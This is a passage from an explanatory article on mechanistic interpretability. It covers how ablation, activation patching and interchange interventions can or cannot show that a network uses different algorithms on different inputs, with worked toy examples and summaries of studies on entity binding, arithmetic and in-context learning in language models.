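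Selective ablation also works only if the two algorithms use different parts of the network. In our original addition network, setting h to 0 makes every answer wrong in both regimes, since both algorithms use h. In the two-site network, setting the x + y site to 0 affects only the inputs with x at most 3. Both networks use the same two algorithms on the same inputs, but ablation separates the regimes only in the second.

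Ablation can also suggest that two groups of inputs use different algorithms when they use the same one. A network might always add x and y first, but store the sum at one site when x is even and at another when x is odd. Disabling either site would then impair the network on only one group of inputs, even though the algorithm is the same for both. Opposite deficits can occur even in a network without separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice in which partial damage to a small network of this kind produced them. Ablation is thus better evidence that two groups of inputs depend on different components than that they use different algorithms.

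### Why the training rule does not settle the matter

In the two-route control, the researchers also knew which rule each prompt required. The same six tokens and query had to produce different answers under the two cues, which is strong evidence that something in the computation differed. But a training rule specifies only the correct answers, and a network may learn several ways to compute them. The addition network, for example, has two algorithms for the single rule "output the sum".

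A debate about modular addition shows how difficult it is to infer an algorithm from a rule. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 when counting to 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on this task could learn different algorithms. Both place each number on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, while the "pizza" algorithm works from the point halfway between the two numbers' positions. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other.

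Later work disputed that clock and pizza are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argued that both follow a single template, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates and the network outputs the number on which the groups agree. On this view, clock and pizza are different implementations of one abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) compared whole groups of neurons instead of individual ones, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that the two kinds of network not only use the same algorithm but also represent numbers in equivalent ways.

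Part of this dispute is about the level of description, and the same question arises for the addition network. If the high-level model has separate variables for x + y and y + z, the network uses two algorithms. If it has a single variable P for the partial sum, the network uses one algorithm with a condition in it, which adds two of the numbers and then the third. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the inputs use different algorithms depends on which variables the researcher chooses for the high-level model. The researcher should choose them before patching.

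### What errors reveal

A wrong answer often reflects how the network arrived at it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, one variant of the copying task put the target before the five repeated words instead of after them. Pythia-160m got none of these prompts right. In 94.2% of cases it gave the word that had followed the five words at their first occurrence. Its usual copying rule would produce that word, so the error shows that the model was still applying the same rule.

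Errors can also be evidence of two routes. When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-copying heads in a model and asked it to copy a sentence, the model paraphrased it. Another model, asked to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it as a one-line expression with much the same meaning. A purely token-by-token copier probably wouldn't make this kind of mistake, so a second route that works with meaning is a good explanation.

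But different errors need not come from separate circuits. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads that, when disabled, make a model's answers resemble one of two language disorders. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with simplified grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Across 13 pairs of sets, the sets for the two disorders shared 517 heads. Some of that overlap came from the way the search handled ties, but without those heads the sets still shared 383, compared with 156 expected by chance.

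Error rates are even weaker evidence than kinds of error, because a single algorithm may fail more often on some inputs than on others. The smallest Pythia model copied 67% of the most common words correctly but only 30% of the rarest, and the study found no reliable sign that it used different mechanisms for them. Errors also can't help when a network makes none, as is the case for our addition network.

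### When several explanations fit

If independent evidence suggests a division of the inputs, the next step is to test an algorithm on each side of it, using only patches between inputs on that side. A perfect score on each side is not conclusive, because more than one algorithm can score perfectly on the same network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. They tested two algorithms by hand. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether either "A without B" or "B without A" holds. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, under a combined total of 159 different alignments. In a separate search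 for circuits, they found 85 that computed the function perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. These networks are tiny, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

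If a researcher tested the first algorithm on half of the inputs to the "exclusive or" network and the second on the other half, both would score perfectly. The network would seem to have two regimes, even though either algorithm would have scored perfectly on all the inputs. To establish that there are two regimes, the researcher also has to show that each algorithm fails in the other's regime.

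The addition network passes this stricter test. Each algorithm is right on every pair within its own regime but on few pairs within the other. "Add x and y first" is right for only 37,800 of the 490,000 large-x pairs (7.7%), and "add y and z first" is right for only 8,200 of the 90,000 small-x pairs (9.1%). The wrong algorithm is right by coincidence when x − z is the same for base and source. Because none of these patches crosses between regimes, the researcher can use the two regimes to explain a failed cross-regime patch without circular reasoning.

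This result is convincing because each algorithm fails at the same place and on the same pairs where the other succeeds. A low score alone would not be convincing.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the aim is only to predict or control a network's behaviour, several explanations may serve equally well. When inputs are sorted into regimes, however, the choice of explanation matters in practice, because it determines which pairs count as cross-regime and so which failures a researcher may set aside.

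*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing any explanation against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The corresponding test for regimes is to run the whole procedure on a network known to use one algorithm and check whether it still finds several. Grouping inputs by failed patches fails this test because it finds three regimes in the "p and q" network.

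## What if the network runs several algorithms at once?

In the networks described so far, a single algorithm determined the answer on each input. A network could also run two algorithms on every input and combine their results, with weights that depend on the input. The addition network has a simple variant of this kind, which we can call the graded network. It fills two sites on every input, a = x + y and b = y + z, and then computes

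$$\text{output} = w\,(a + z) + (1 - w)(b + x), \qquad w = \frac{10 - x}{10}$$

Both brackets equal x + y + z, so the output is always correct when nothing is patched. The second step reads x directly from the input, so a patch at a or b leaves the weight w unchanged. For the base (2, 4, 5), w is 0.8. Copying site a from (7, 1, 4) sets a to 8, and the output becomes 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 11 = 12.6.

| | Source (7, 1, 4), base (2, 4, 5) | Source (2, 4, 5), base (7, 1, 4) |
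|---|---|---|
| No patch | 11 | 12 |
| Copy site a | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| "Add x and y first" predicts | 13 | 10 |
| Copy site b | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| "Add y and z first" predicts | 7 | 16 |

In the left-hand column, copying site a moves the output 80% of the way from 11 to 13, and copying site b moves it 20% of the way from 11 to 7. In the right-hand column, the shares are 30% and 70%. Each patch measures the weight of one of the algorithms on the base input.

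The graded network has no natural boundary between regimes. Strictly speaking, all its inputs belong to one regime, because the network always runs the same two algorithms. But their weights depend on the input. "Add x and y first" has a weight of 0.9 when x = 1 and 0.1 when x = 9. The further apart the weights for two inputs are, the more cross-regime the pair is. A selector with two values can't represent these degrees, so the high-level model must include the weight itself.

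A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close each patch comes to the predicted number. None of the four patches gives exactly that number, so all four fail. If the network rounded its output to a whole number, the 12.6 would become 13 and pass, while the other three would still fail. A similar problem arises when a researcher records only a language model's most likely next word.

### Three ways to find the same word

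Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a graded mixture in language models. They studied entity binding, in which a model reads a list of groups of associated words and answers a question about one group, as in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier studies had concluded that models find the answer by its position in the list, but the most convincing of these studies used only two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20. They tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two versions of the task, and two of those models on all ten.

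They distinguish three mechanisms, each of which they write as a high-level model with one intermediate variable:

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the group that the question is about, and takes the answer from the group with that number.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word that the question mentions, and takes the answer from the group containing that word.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer word itself, and outputs that word if it finds it in the text.

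The reason for the reflexive mechanism is that these models process text from left to right, so each position can only use information from earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" can't include information about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it can store a pointer to Tim at the word "tea", pick up the pointer when "tea" recurs in the question, and follow it back to the name.

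On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so correct answers do not reveal which one the model used.

### One pair of prompts with four possible answers

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
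| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Ordinary answer | tea | pie |

They copied the model's entire state at the last position of the prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The patched run still has the base's list, but its information about the question now comes from the source. Each mechanism predicts a different output:

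- The positional mechanism predicts "jam". The source's question was about the second group, and the second group of the base contains jam.
- The lexical mechanism predicts "ale", because the source's question named Ann, and Ann loves ale in the base.
- The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie". The pointer leads to the word "pie", which also occurs in the base.
- If the patch has no effect, the output remains "tea".

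The model's answer shows which mechanism most influenced that run. A test of the positional hypothesis alone would count "jam" as a pass and anything else as a failure, so it would not distinguish between "ale", "pie" and "tea". But "ale" and "pie" are evidence for a particular rival mechanism, while "tea" suggests that the patch missed the relevant state.

A pass can also mislead when the mechanisms predict the same answer. If Ann had come first in the source's list as well, the positional and lexical mechanisms would both have predicted "ale", so a pass for one could have been caused by the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran patches in which the positional mechanism predicted the same answer as one of the other two, and the model consistently gave that answer. On such pairs, the positional hypothesis would score well even at places in the list where position has little influence.

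The pair above leaves one ambiguity. "Pie" is also the source's own answer, so the patch might have copied the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the source with a word that was absent from the base, such as "cod". If the state held the finished answer, the patched model should output "cod". If it held a pointer, the pointer would have no target in the base prompt. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the layer they had chosen. It did when they patched one layer later, so the model can output a word that is missing from its prompt. A pair of prompts can only separate the explanations that the researcher has thought of.

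### Results by position in the list

With 20 groups, how much each mechanism influenced the output depended on the position that the patch carried over from the source. In Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the output when the source's question was about the first or last group. When the question was about a group in the middle of the list, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of outputs.

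The other mechanisms had more influence there, and how much each contributed depended on which word the question asked for. Most versions of the task had three words per group, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. The main alternative was the reflexive mechanism when the question asked for the first word of the group, and the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last. Both contributed when it asked for the middle word. This fits the explanation based on reading direction.

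Some outputs matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from groups near the position that the positional mechanism indicated, and they became rarer with distance from it. The model seems to represent position only roughly in the middle of a long list. Its internal states for the middle groups also overlapped, while those for the first and last groups were easy to tell apart.

The weakness in the middle grew as the list went from 3 groups to 20. This was mainly due to the number of groups rather than the length of the text, since padding the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-group lists changed the results only slightly. But as the padding approached 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the lexical mechanism lost influence, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

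Questions about the first and tenth groups are thus a cross-regime pair only in the sense that the model weighs the same mechanisms differently for each. The weighting changes gradually between them, so any sharp division of these inputs, including the automatic one that Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, needs a cut-off.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms into one high-level model. It gives each group i in the base's list a score:

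$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate (2, 1 and 3 in the example with Ann). The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of one group. The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width σ depends on the position. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

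The high-level model builds on the combined causal models of Pîslar and colleagues, which set a variable to null on inputs outside its cell. Here all three variables are active on every input, so the model makes a prediction for every patch between such prompts. Each prediction is a probability for each group instead of a single answer.

To fit the weights, they ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the language model's probabilities within each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. The table shows how closely several versions of the high-level model matched Gemma-2-2b on the music task. A score of 1 means identical probabilities, and 0 means no overlap.

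| High-level model | First word asked for | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, positional term without spread | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only, with spread | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
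| Positional term only, without spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full mixture averages 0.95. The older view, which leaves out two of the mechanisms and assumes the model always picks the exact position, averages 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability. Much of that failure comes from assuming the position is exact, since the positional term alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84 when the spread is included.

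The formula also leaves out interactions between the mechanisms. In the patching experiments, the lexical mechanism had more effect when it indicated a group near the one indicated by the positional mechanism, and less when its group was near the one indicated by the reflexive mechanism. The formula adds the three terms, so these interactions can't matter much for the average fit.

A good fit to averages does not prove that the model mixes the mechanisms within a single run. The average over 150 patches could look the same if the model used only the positional mechanism in some runs and only the lexical mechanism in others. Better evidence comes from patches in which the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed a word missing from the base, for example because the source's question was about "Max" instead of "Ann". The model then relied on position alone, with the usual inaccuracy in the middle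 of the list. A run that carried only a lexical signal would have had no positional information to use. The copied state therefore probably contained several signals at once, even in runs where one of them determined the answer.

### How the mixture differs between networks

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) tested 22 models with the same kind of prompt pairs, using 29 combinations of task and question. Thirteen of the models encode word positions the same way in every layer, and the other nine are hybrids that vary the encoding between layers. Of the three mechanisms, the positional one had the largest share in all 13 uniform models, while either the lexical or the reflexive one had the largest share in each of the nine hybrids. The table gives the percentage of patches with each outcome for four of the models.

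| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B (uniform) | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (uniform) | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B (hybrid) | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-4 12B (hybrid) | 12.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 40.3 |

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that another group had trained with the same settings except for the attention and position design. On one task, limiting how far half of the layers could attend, while keeping all position encoding, did not reduce the positional share, which was 17.6% without the limit and 19.4% with it. When the layers that still attended to the whole text also had no position encoding, the positional share fell from 19.4% to 10.0%, and the lexical share rose from 46.6% to 68.6%.

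The last two columns of the table show how much information a pass-or-fail score would leave out. A test of the positional mechanism would score Gemma-4 2B at 17% and Gemma-4 12B at 13%, but the first model usually followed another mechanism, while in the second the patch most often had no effect. If the answers in the "other answer" column cluster near the indicated position, as they did in Gemma-2-2b, many of them are near misses by the positional mechanism, and the positional column understates that mechanism's influence.

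Training data can change the mixture too. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer to match coloured shapes with labels, using text that described at most eight shapes. Patching showed that its final layer relied almost entirely on position. They then trained it further on pictures instead of descriptions, so that the order of the shapes was no help, and afterwards reintroduced text. The resulting model mainly used the lexical mechanism, even on text. When they instead added meaningless filler to the text-only training, the model still relied mostly on position and made modest use of the lexical mechanism. Accuracy on lists longer than those in training was 37.2% for the text-only model, 57.5% with filler and 69.5% with pictures.

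The proportions depend on how one measures them. For Qwen2.5, Buzeta and colleagues report a lexical signal about 1.2 times as strong as the positional one, but Enouen and Galhotra found more than twice as many positional as lexical outcomes in the 7-billion-parameter version. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, because the balance in their results varied between tasks. A mixture estimated on one set of prompts may not hold for another.

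### When one mechanism hides another

A patch can fail to reveal a mechanism because a stronger mechanism determines the output. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, such as "Which colour is to the left of the green square?" These models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of states, and a language model, which reads the grid. Either part could work out the order of the squares.

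The researchers patched between pairs of pictures so that the left and right squares exchanged their position information but kept their colours. The answer did not reliably change when they patched only the squares' states, but it switched to the square on the opposite side when they also patched the strips of background around the squares. The image encoder had also spread the position information over the background.

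The language model can also work out the order for itself, although the first experiment did not show this. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information by replacing each square's states with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's states with those from an empty picture. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Patching only the squares' states now switched the answer, in the middle layers of the language model.

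Cui and colleagues also scored their patches by the average probability of the predicted answer, whether or not it was the most likely one. If a patch raises that probability from 5% to 40% while another answer stays at 50%, their score rises, but the patch still counts as a failure under the usual IIA.

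## Does the patch carry a partial result, the choice of algorithm, or both?

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance what a copied state contains. If the source and the base use different algorithms, the state could hold a partial result, the choice of algorithm, both of these, the source's finished answer, or something the base run can't use. The table lists the effect each possibility would have and a control experiment that helps identify it.

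| What the patch carries | Effect on the base run | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Partial result only | The base's algorithm continues with the source's value | A source with the base's algorithm but a different value should also change the output |
| Selector only | The source's algorithm continues with the base's own value | A source with the same value but another algorithm should change the output |
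| Both | The source's algorithm continues with the source's value | Both of the controls above should change the output, and smaller patches may separate the two effects |
| Finished answer | The output is the source's ordinary answer | The effect should disappear at earlier layers, or at positions that come before the question |
| Nothing usable | The output stays the same, or matches no prediction | The same patch should work between two inputs with the same algorithm |

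In the flag network, for example, the base (2, 4, 5) and the source (7, 2, 4) use different algorithms but have the same partial sum, 6, so any change in the output must come from the flag. Copying the sum alone leaves the output at 11, while copying the flag as well changes it to 6 + 2 = 8.

Researchers rarely know the partial results of a trained network, so they usually match the visible inputs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did this with Gemma-2 9B. Two prompts ended with the same sum, but the examples before it showed ordinary addition in one prompt and added one to every result in the other. Patches had visible effects in layers 32, 36 and 39 at the final equals sign, and in layers 35 and 38 at the answers in the examples. The model processes text from left to right, so its states at the examples can't contain the answer to a sum that comes later. An effect there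 is evidence that the patch carried the rule. A patch at the final equals sign could also carry the finished answer.

### Separating the choice from the numbers

The layer matters because a model may select its operations before it brings in the numbers. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, using two kinds of word-problem pair. In the first kind, both problems had the same numbers, but one needed an extra operation and the other had a clause that required no calculation, so that they were equally long. In the second kind, the problems needed the same operations on different numbers.

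They replaced the states over the whole question, one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the base's correct answer moved towards its level in the source run. For pairs with different operations, the effect was complete before layer 22 but only 21% at layer 36. For pairs with different numbers, it fell from 62% at layer 39 to 26% at layer 40. The model had apparently taken the operations from the question by layer 36, and the numbers about four layers later.

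Patches at the end of the prompt gave consistent results. When Qu and Gomes patched only the position just before the answer, the effect of different numbers rose from 12% at layer 39 to 48% at layer 40. To test the operations, they gave both problems the same written solution, which omitted the extra step, and patched its last token. The effect on the model's tendency to stop reasoning and answer rose from 8% at layer 30 to 88% at layer 36.

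A patch at the end of the prompt in layers 36 to 39 might therefore carry the choice of operations without the numbers. This inference combines two separate tests, one with written reasoning and one without. The copied state in the first test may have contained only a signal that the solution was finished, rather than a full plan. Problems with different operations also don't necessarily use different algorithms, because the model could follow one general procedure in which the list of operations is part of the content.

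### Partial result or finished answer?

A patch can change the output without carrying a partial result. Merin examined this in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) with two-step problems, such as b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b, in which a model had to give the value of a without writing down b. Merin replaced the model's whole state at every layer for the five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer.

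The output matched the prediction for a copied b in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. In pairs with different answers, it matched the source's answer in 8%. Patching the token of one of the original numbers changed the answer as predicted in 88–90% of pairs, so the method could detect a number that the model used. The model therefore did not carry b by itself through those positions, although they may have held a weak early copy of the finished answer.

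### Can an attention head carry the choice of operation?

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) patched between prompts that had the same content but requested different computations. One pair asked for the largest versus the smallest of the same numbers, and another asked for the time some hours after versus before a given time. The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task, and ran its full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations.

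Quirke patched attention heads that already seemed important, including one in Qwen2.5-7B that helps with time arithmetic. Ablating this head damaged the model's answers, and restoring its normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, which more than triples its probability.

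The head seems to have carried general information about the source prompt rather than the choice of addition. The rise was even larger, at 1.338, when the source prompt called for the same computation as the base, and answers in impossible formats also became more likely.

Other heads did no better. For eight heads or sets of heads, Quirke could mostly repair the damage by restoring their output over the prompt, but copying that output between prompts had almost no effect, moved the answer in the wrong direction, or worked no better than the controls. Copying the output of two heads in Llama-3-8B that help with comparisons lowered the log-probability of the source's answer by 0.21 and 0.02.

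These controls show that the patches did not transfer the requested operation. The models could still have a selector in other components, or one spread over more heads than the patches covered.

It is also unclear whether the prompts trigger different algorithms. A model could subtract by adding a negative number, or find the smallest number by reversing the comparison that finds the largest. The two prompts would then trigger the same algorithm with different settings. The time-arithmetic result can't distinguish these possibilities, because the patch transferred neither the choice of algorithm nor a setting.

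To check whether a patch could transfer a selector at all, Quirke trained a small transformer to add and subtract modulo 10, where only the last digit counts. A cue in the prompt indicated the operation. Three training runs from different random starting points all learned the task perfectly. In one of the resulting networks, copying the state at the cue's position transferred the operation in 97% of cases. The other two had no strong selector of this kind at that position. The flag network and our original addition network differ in the same way.

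In Qwen2.5-7B, information about the operation was present but had no such effect. Quirke gave the model problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c, and found a direction in its internal state that separated the two. Adding this direction during the run never made the model give the other operation's answer, in 32 attempts to switch each operation to the other. The evidence is weaker for one of the two switches, because the intervention barely affected the model in that case.

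### Function vectors and the missing choice

A function vector is the average of a model's internal states across many prompts in which it performs the same task. Averaging removes most of the content specific to any one prompt, so the vector mainly represents the task. Quirke credits Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) with showing that some such states work in new prompts.

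As another check on the method, Quirke added a function vector to a prompt that didn't specify which comparison to make, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly requested the opposite comparison, adding the same vector left success at 0%. A selector may thus work only when the base input has not already determined which algorithm runs. In most cross-regime patches it has, which makes them the harder case.

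*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies patches between prompts with different numbers of examples. Each example is a group of three words made from two unrelated words. The third word repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. The model has to complete a final group. Gemma 2-2B follows the ABA rule in 17% of prompts after one example and in 99% after ten.

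Earlier researchers had found three groups of attention heads that contribute to this task. Abstraction heads represent the words by their roles, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the corresponding word. Wessel copied the outputs of these heads from ten-example runs into runs with one example or none. The table shows how often Gemma 2-2B then followed the ABA rule.

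| Heads copied from the ten-example run | Base with one example | Base with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| All three groups | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Retrieval only | 67.0% | 17.5% |
| Induction only | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| Induction only, from a source with different words | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Random heads outside the three groups | 9.0% | 0.5% |

(Abstraction heads act on the examples, so a base with no examples received only the other two groups.)

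The rise from 17% to 88% doesn't by itself show that the patch carried the rule. The source and the base ended with the same words and followed the same rule, so they had the same correct answer. Wessel argues that if the patch had only copied the answer, accuracy would have reached 99%, as in the ten-example runs. That argument is weak, because a patch of only some heads could copy an answer imperfectly. Patching just the retrieval heads, which fetch the answer word, raised accuracy to 67%.

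The source with different words is better evidence that the patch carries the rule, because its answer would be wrong in the base prompt. Copying its induction heads still raised accuracy from 17% to 54% in Gemma 2-2B. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy reached 83% whether or not the words matched. The induction heads therefore carry the rule, and in Gemma 2-2B they also seem to carry some information about particular words.

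When the base has no examples, the source can also determine which rule the model follows. Given the same two words, the model repeated the first after a patch from an ABA source and the second after a patch from an ABB source. Here, too, the sources ended with the base's words, so the patch could have carried the finished answer. But sources with different words also raised accuracy, from 1% to 23% for ABA and from 7.5% to 36.5% for ABB.

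### One algorithm at different strengths?

Wessel concludes that a model given one example uses the same circuit as a model given ten, only more weakly. In Gemma 2-2B, the five most important heads for induction and for retrieval barely changed as the number of examples increased, while the effect of the leading induction head on the ABB rule grew about eightfold. If Wessel is right, patching from ten examples to one is a within-regime patch that strengthens a weak signal.

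However, this evidence is incomplete because Wessel ranked the heads using only prompts that the model answered correctly. With one example, that excludes most of the ABA prompts, and the model may have been doing something else on those. The ranking was also less stable in Qwen 3-4B, where only one of the top five induction heads stayed in the top five throughout.

Patches between ABA and ABB are better candidates for cross-regime pairs, since the rules require different answers for the same words. But "repeat the first word" and "repeat the second word" could also be one algorithm that copies from different positions. The same patch would carry the choice of algorithm if we describe the rules as two algorithms, and a partial result (the position to copy from) if we describe them as one.

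Wessel also built a function vector for each rule and added it to prompts with no examples. The vector raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads. So the vector seems to supply the rule, while the base run still has to find the word. This is close to a patch that moves only the selector. But reaching 86% required scaling the vector to 25 times its natural size. At its natural size, accuracy was 2%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the later heads can respond to than of how they receive the rule in an ordinary run.

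### From written reasoning to a direct answer

Chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing, lets the model write down a partial result and read it again later. The model can't do this when it answers directly, so the two modes may well use different algorithms.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patched activations in Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 arithmetic word problems. They copied the outputs of attention heads at each word of the model's written reasoning into the run where it answered directly, at the position just after "The answer is". No single head had much effect, so they grouped the words by part of speech, chose up to three heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together.

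Two measures compare the outputs at the first token of the answer. The first is the distance between the patched output and the output with written reasoning, which ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to about 0.693. The second is the recovered margin. The correct answer's lead over its strongest rival differs between the two modes, and the recovered margin is how much of that difference the patch made up.

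| Source of the copied states | Distance | Recovered margin |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | 0 |
| Reasoning about the same problem | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| Reasoning about a different problem | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| Random numbers | 0.402 | −0.003 |

Patching from a different problem reduced the distance by 88% as much as patching from the same problem, and recovered 54% as much of the margin. A different problem generally has different numbers and a different answer, so much of the effect probably didn't depend on copying a partial result or a finished answer. It could come from a signal about the mode of reasoning, or from something simpler, such as the expected form of the answer. The additional effect of patching from the same problem could come from either a partial result or the finished answer, since written reasoning often states the answer before its last sentence.

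Dura and colleagues chose heads separately for each base problem, according to how well each head moved that problem's output in the desired direction. This makes the different-problem result harder to interpret, because some states from an unrelated problem will move the output that way by chance. The random control had a similar selection step, but it had fewer candidates because it used only one random state per head.

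Ablation suggests that the two modes share components. Disabling the heads chosen by distance reduced accuracy with written reasoning from 66% to 0%, while disabling randomly chosen heads reduced it to 38%. On bare equations, disabling the chosen heads reduced accuracy from 34% to 9%, while disabling random heads made no difference. For direct answers to word problems, accuracy fell from 31% to 12.5%, but disabling random heads lowered it to 15.6%, a difference of one problem out of 32.

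The patch came after "The answer is", too late for the model to write down partial results, so it could affect only how the model chose its answer. Even a perfect result would therefore not have shown that the direct run had switched to reasoning step by step.

### When neither algorithm can use the state

A patch that has no effect is hard to interpret without a similar patch that works. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) patched between differently worded prompts for the same task. For tasks such as forming plurals and finding antonyms, the patch fully recovered the correct answer at some layer in four or five of six models. For reversing a word and changing the sentiment of a text, it recovered nothing at any layer in five of the six. If patching fails between two prompts for the same task, its failure between two tasks is not evidence that they use incompatible algorithms.

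A state can also contain information that the model no longer uses. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, so the model had to identify the country without naming it. At a later token, a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal states) could identify the country with 92–100% accuracy, but replacing the entire state there did not change the answer. A researcher who patched only that position might wrongly conclude that the two runs used incompatible algorithms.

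*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) copied states between two versions of a model from different stages of training, which could in principle use different algorithms. To control for disruption, it also copied states between the two versions on the same problem, where the content is the same and any damage must come from moving a state between versions. The paper also tested whether the effect of a patch depended on which version produced the state and which received it. Over 15 pairs of problems, it found almost no such dependence, so there was no sign that the two versions encoded the relevant information differently.

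The same comparison would be useful within a single network. A researcher could patch states from each regime into itself and the other, then measure whether they work better in their own regime. If they work equally well in both, each algorithm can use the other's states at the patched location.

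## Can interchange interventions show where one algorithm ends and another begins?

In the addition network, we know that the boundary between the two algorithms lies at x = 3. In a trained network, a researcher could try to find the boundary by patching between every pair of inputs to test a hypothesis, then grouping the inputs between which the patches succeed. Researchers first used this method to find the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. Finding those inputs does not show whether a different algorithm handles the rest.

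### Sets without exceptions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied how BERT, an early language model, judges whether one sentence follows from another. They used 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, if some children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference goes from flowers to plants instead. Their proposed algorithm stores which word is more general and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not".

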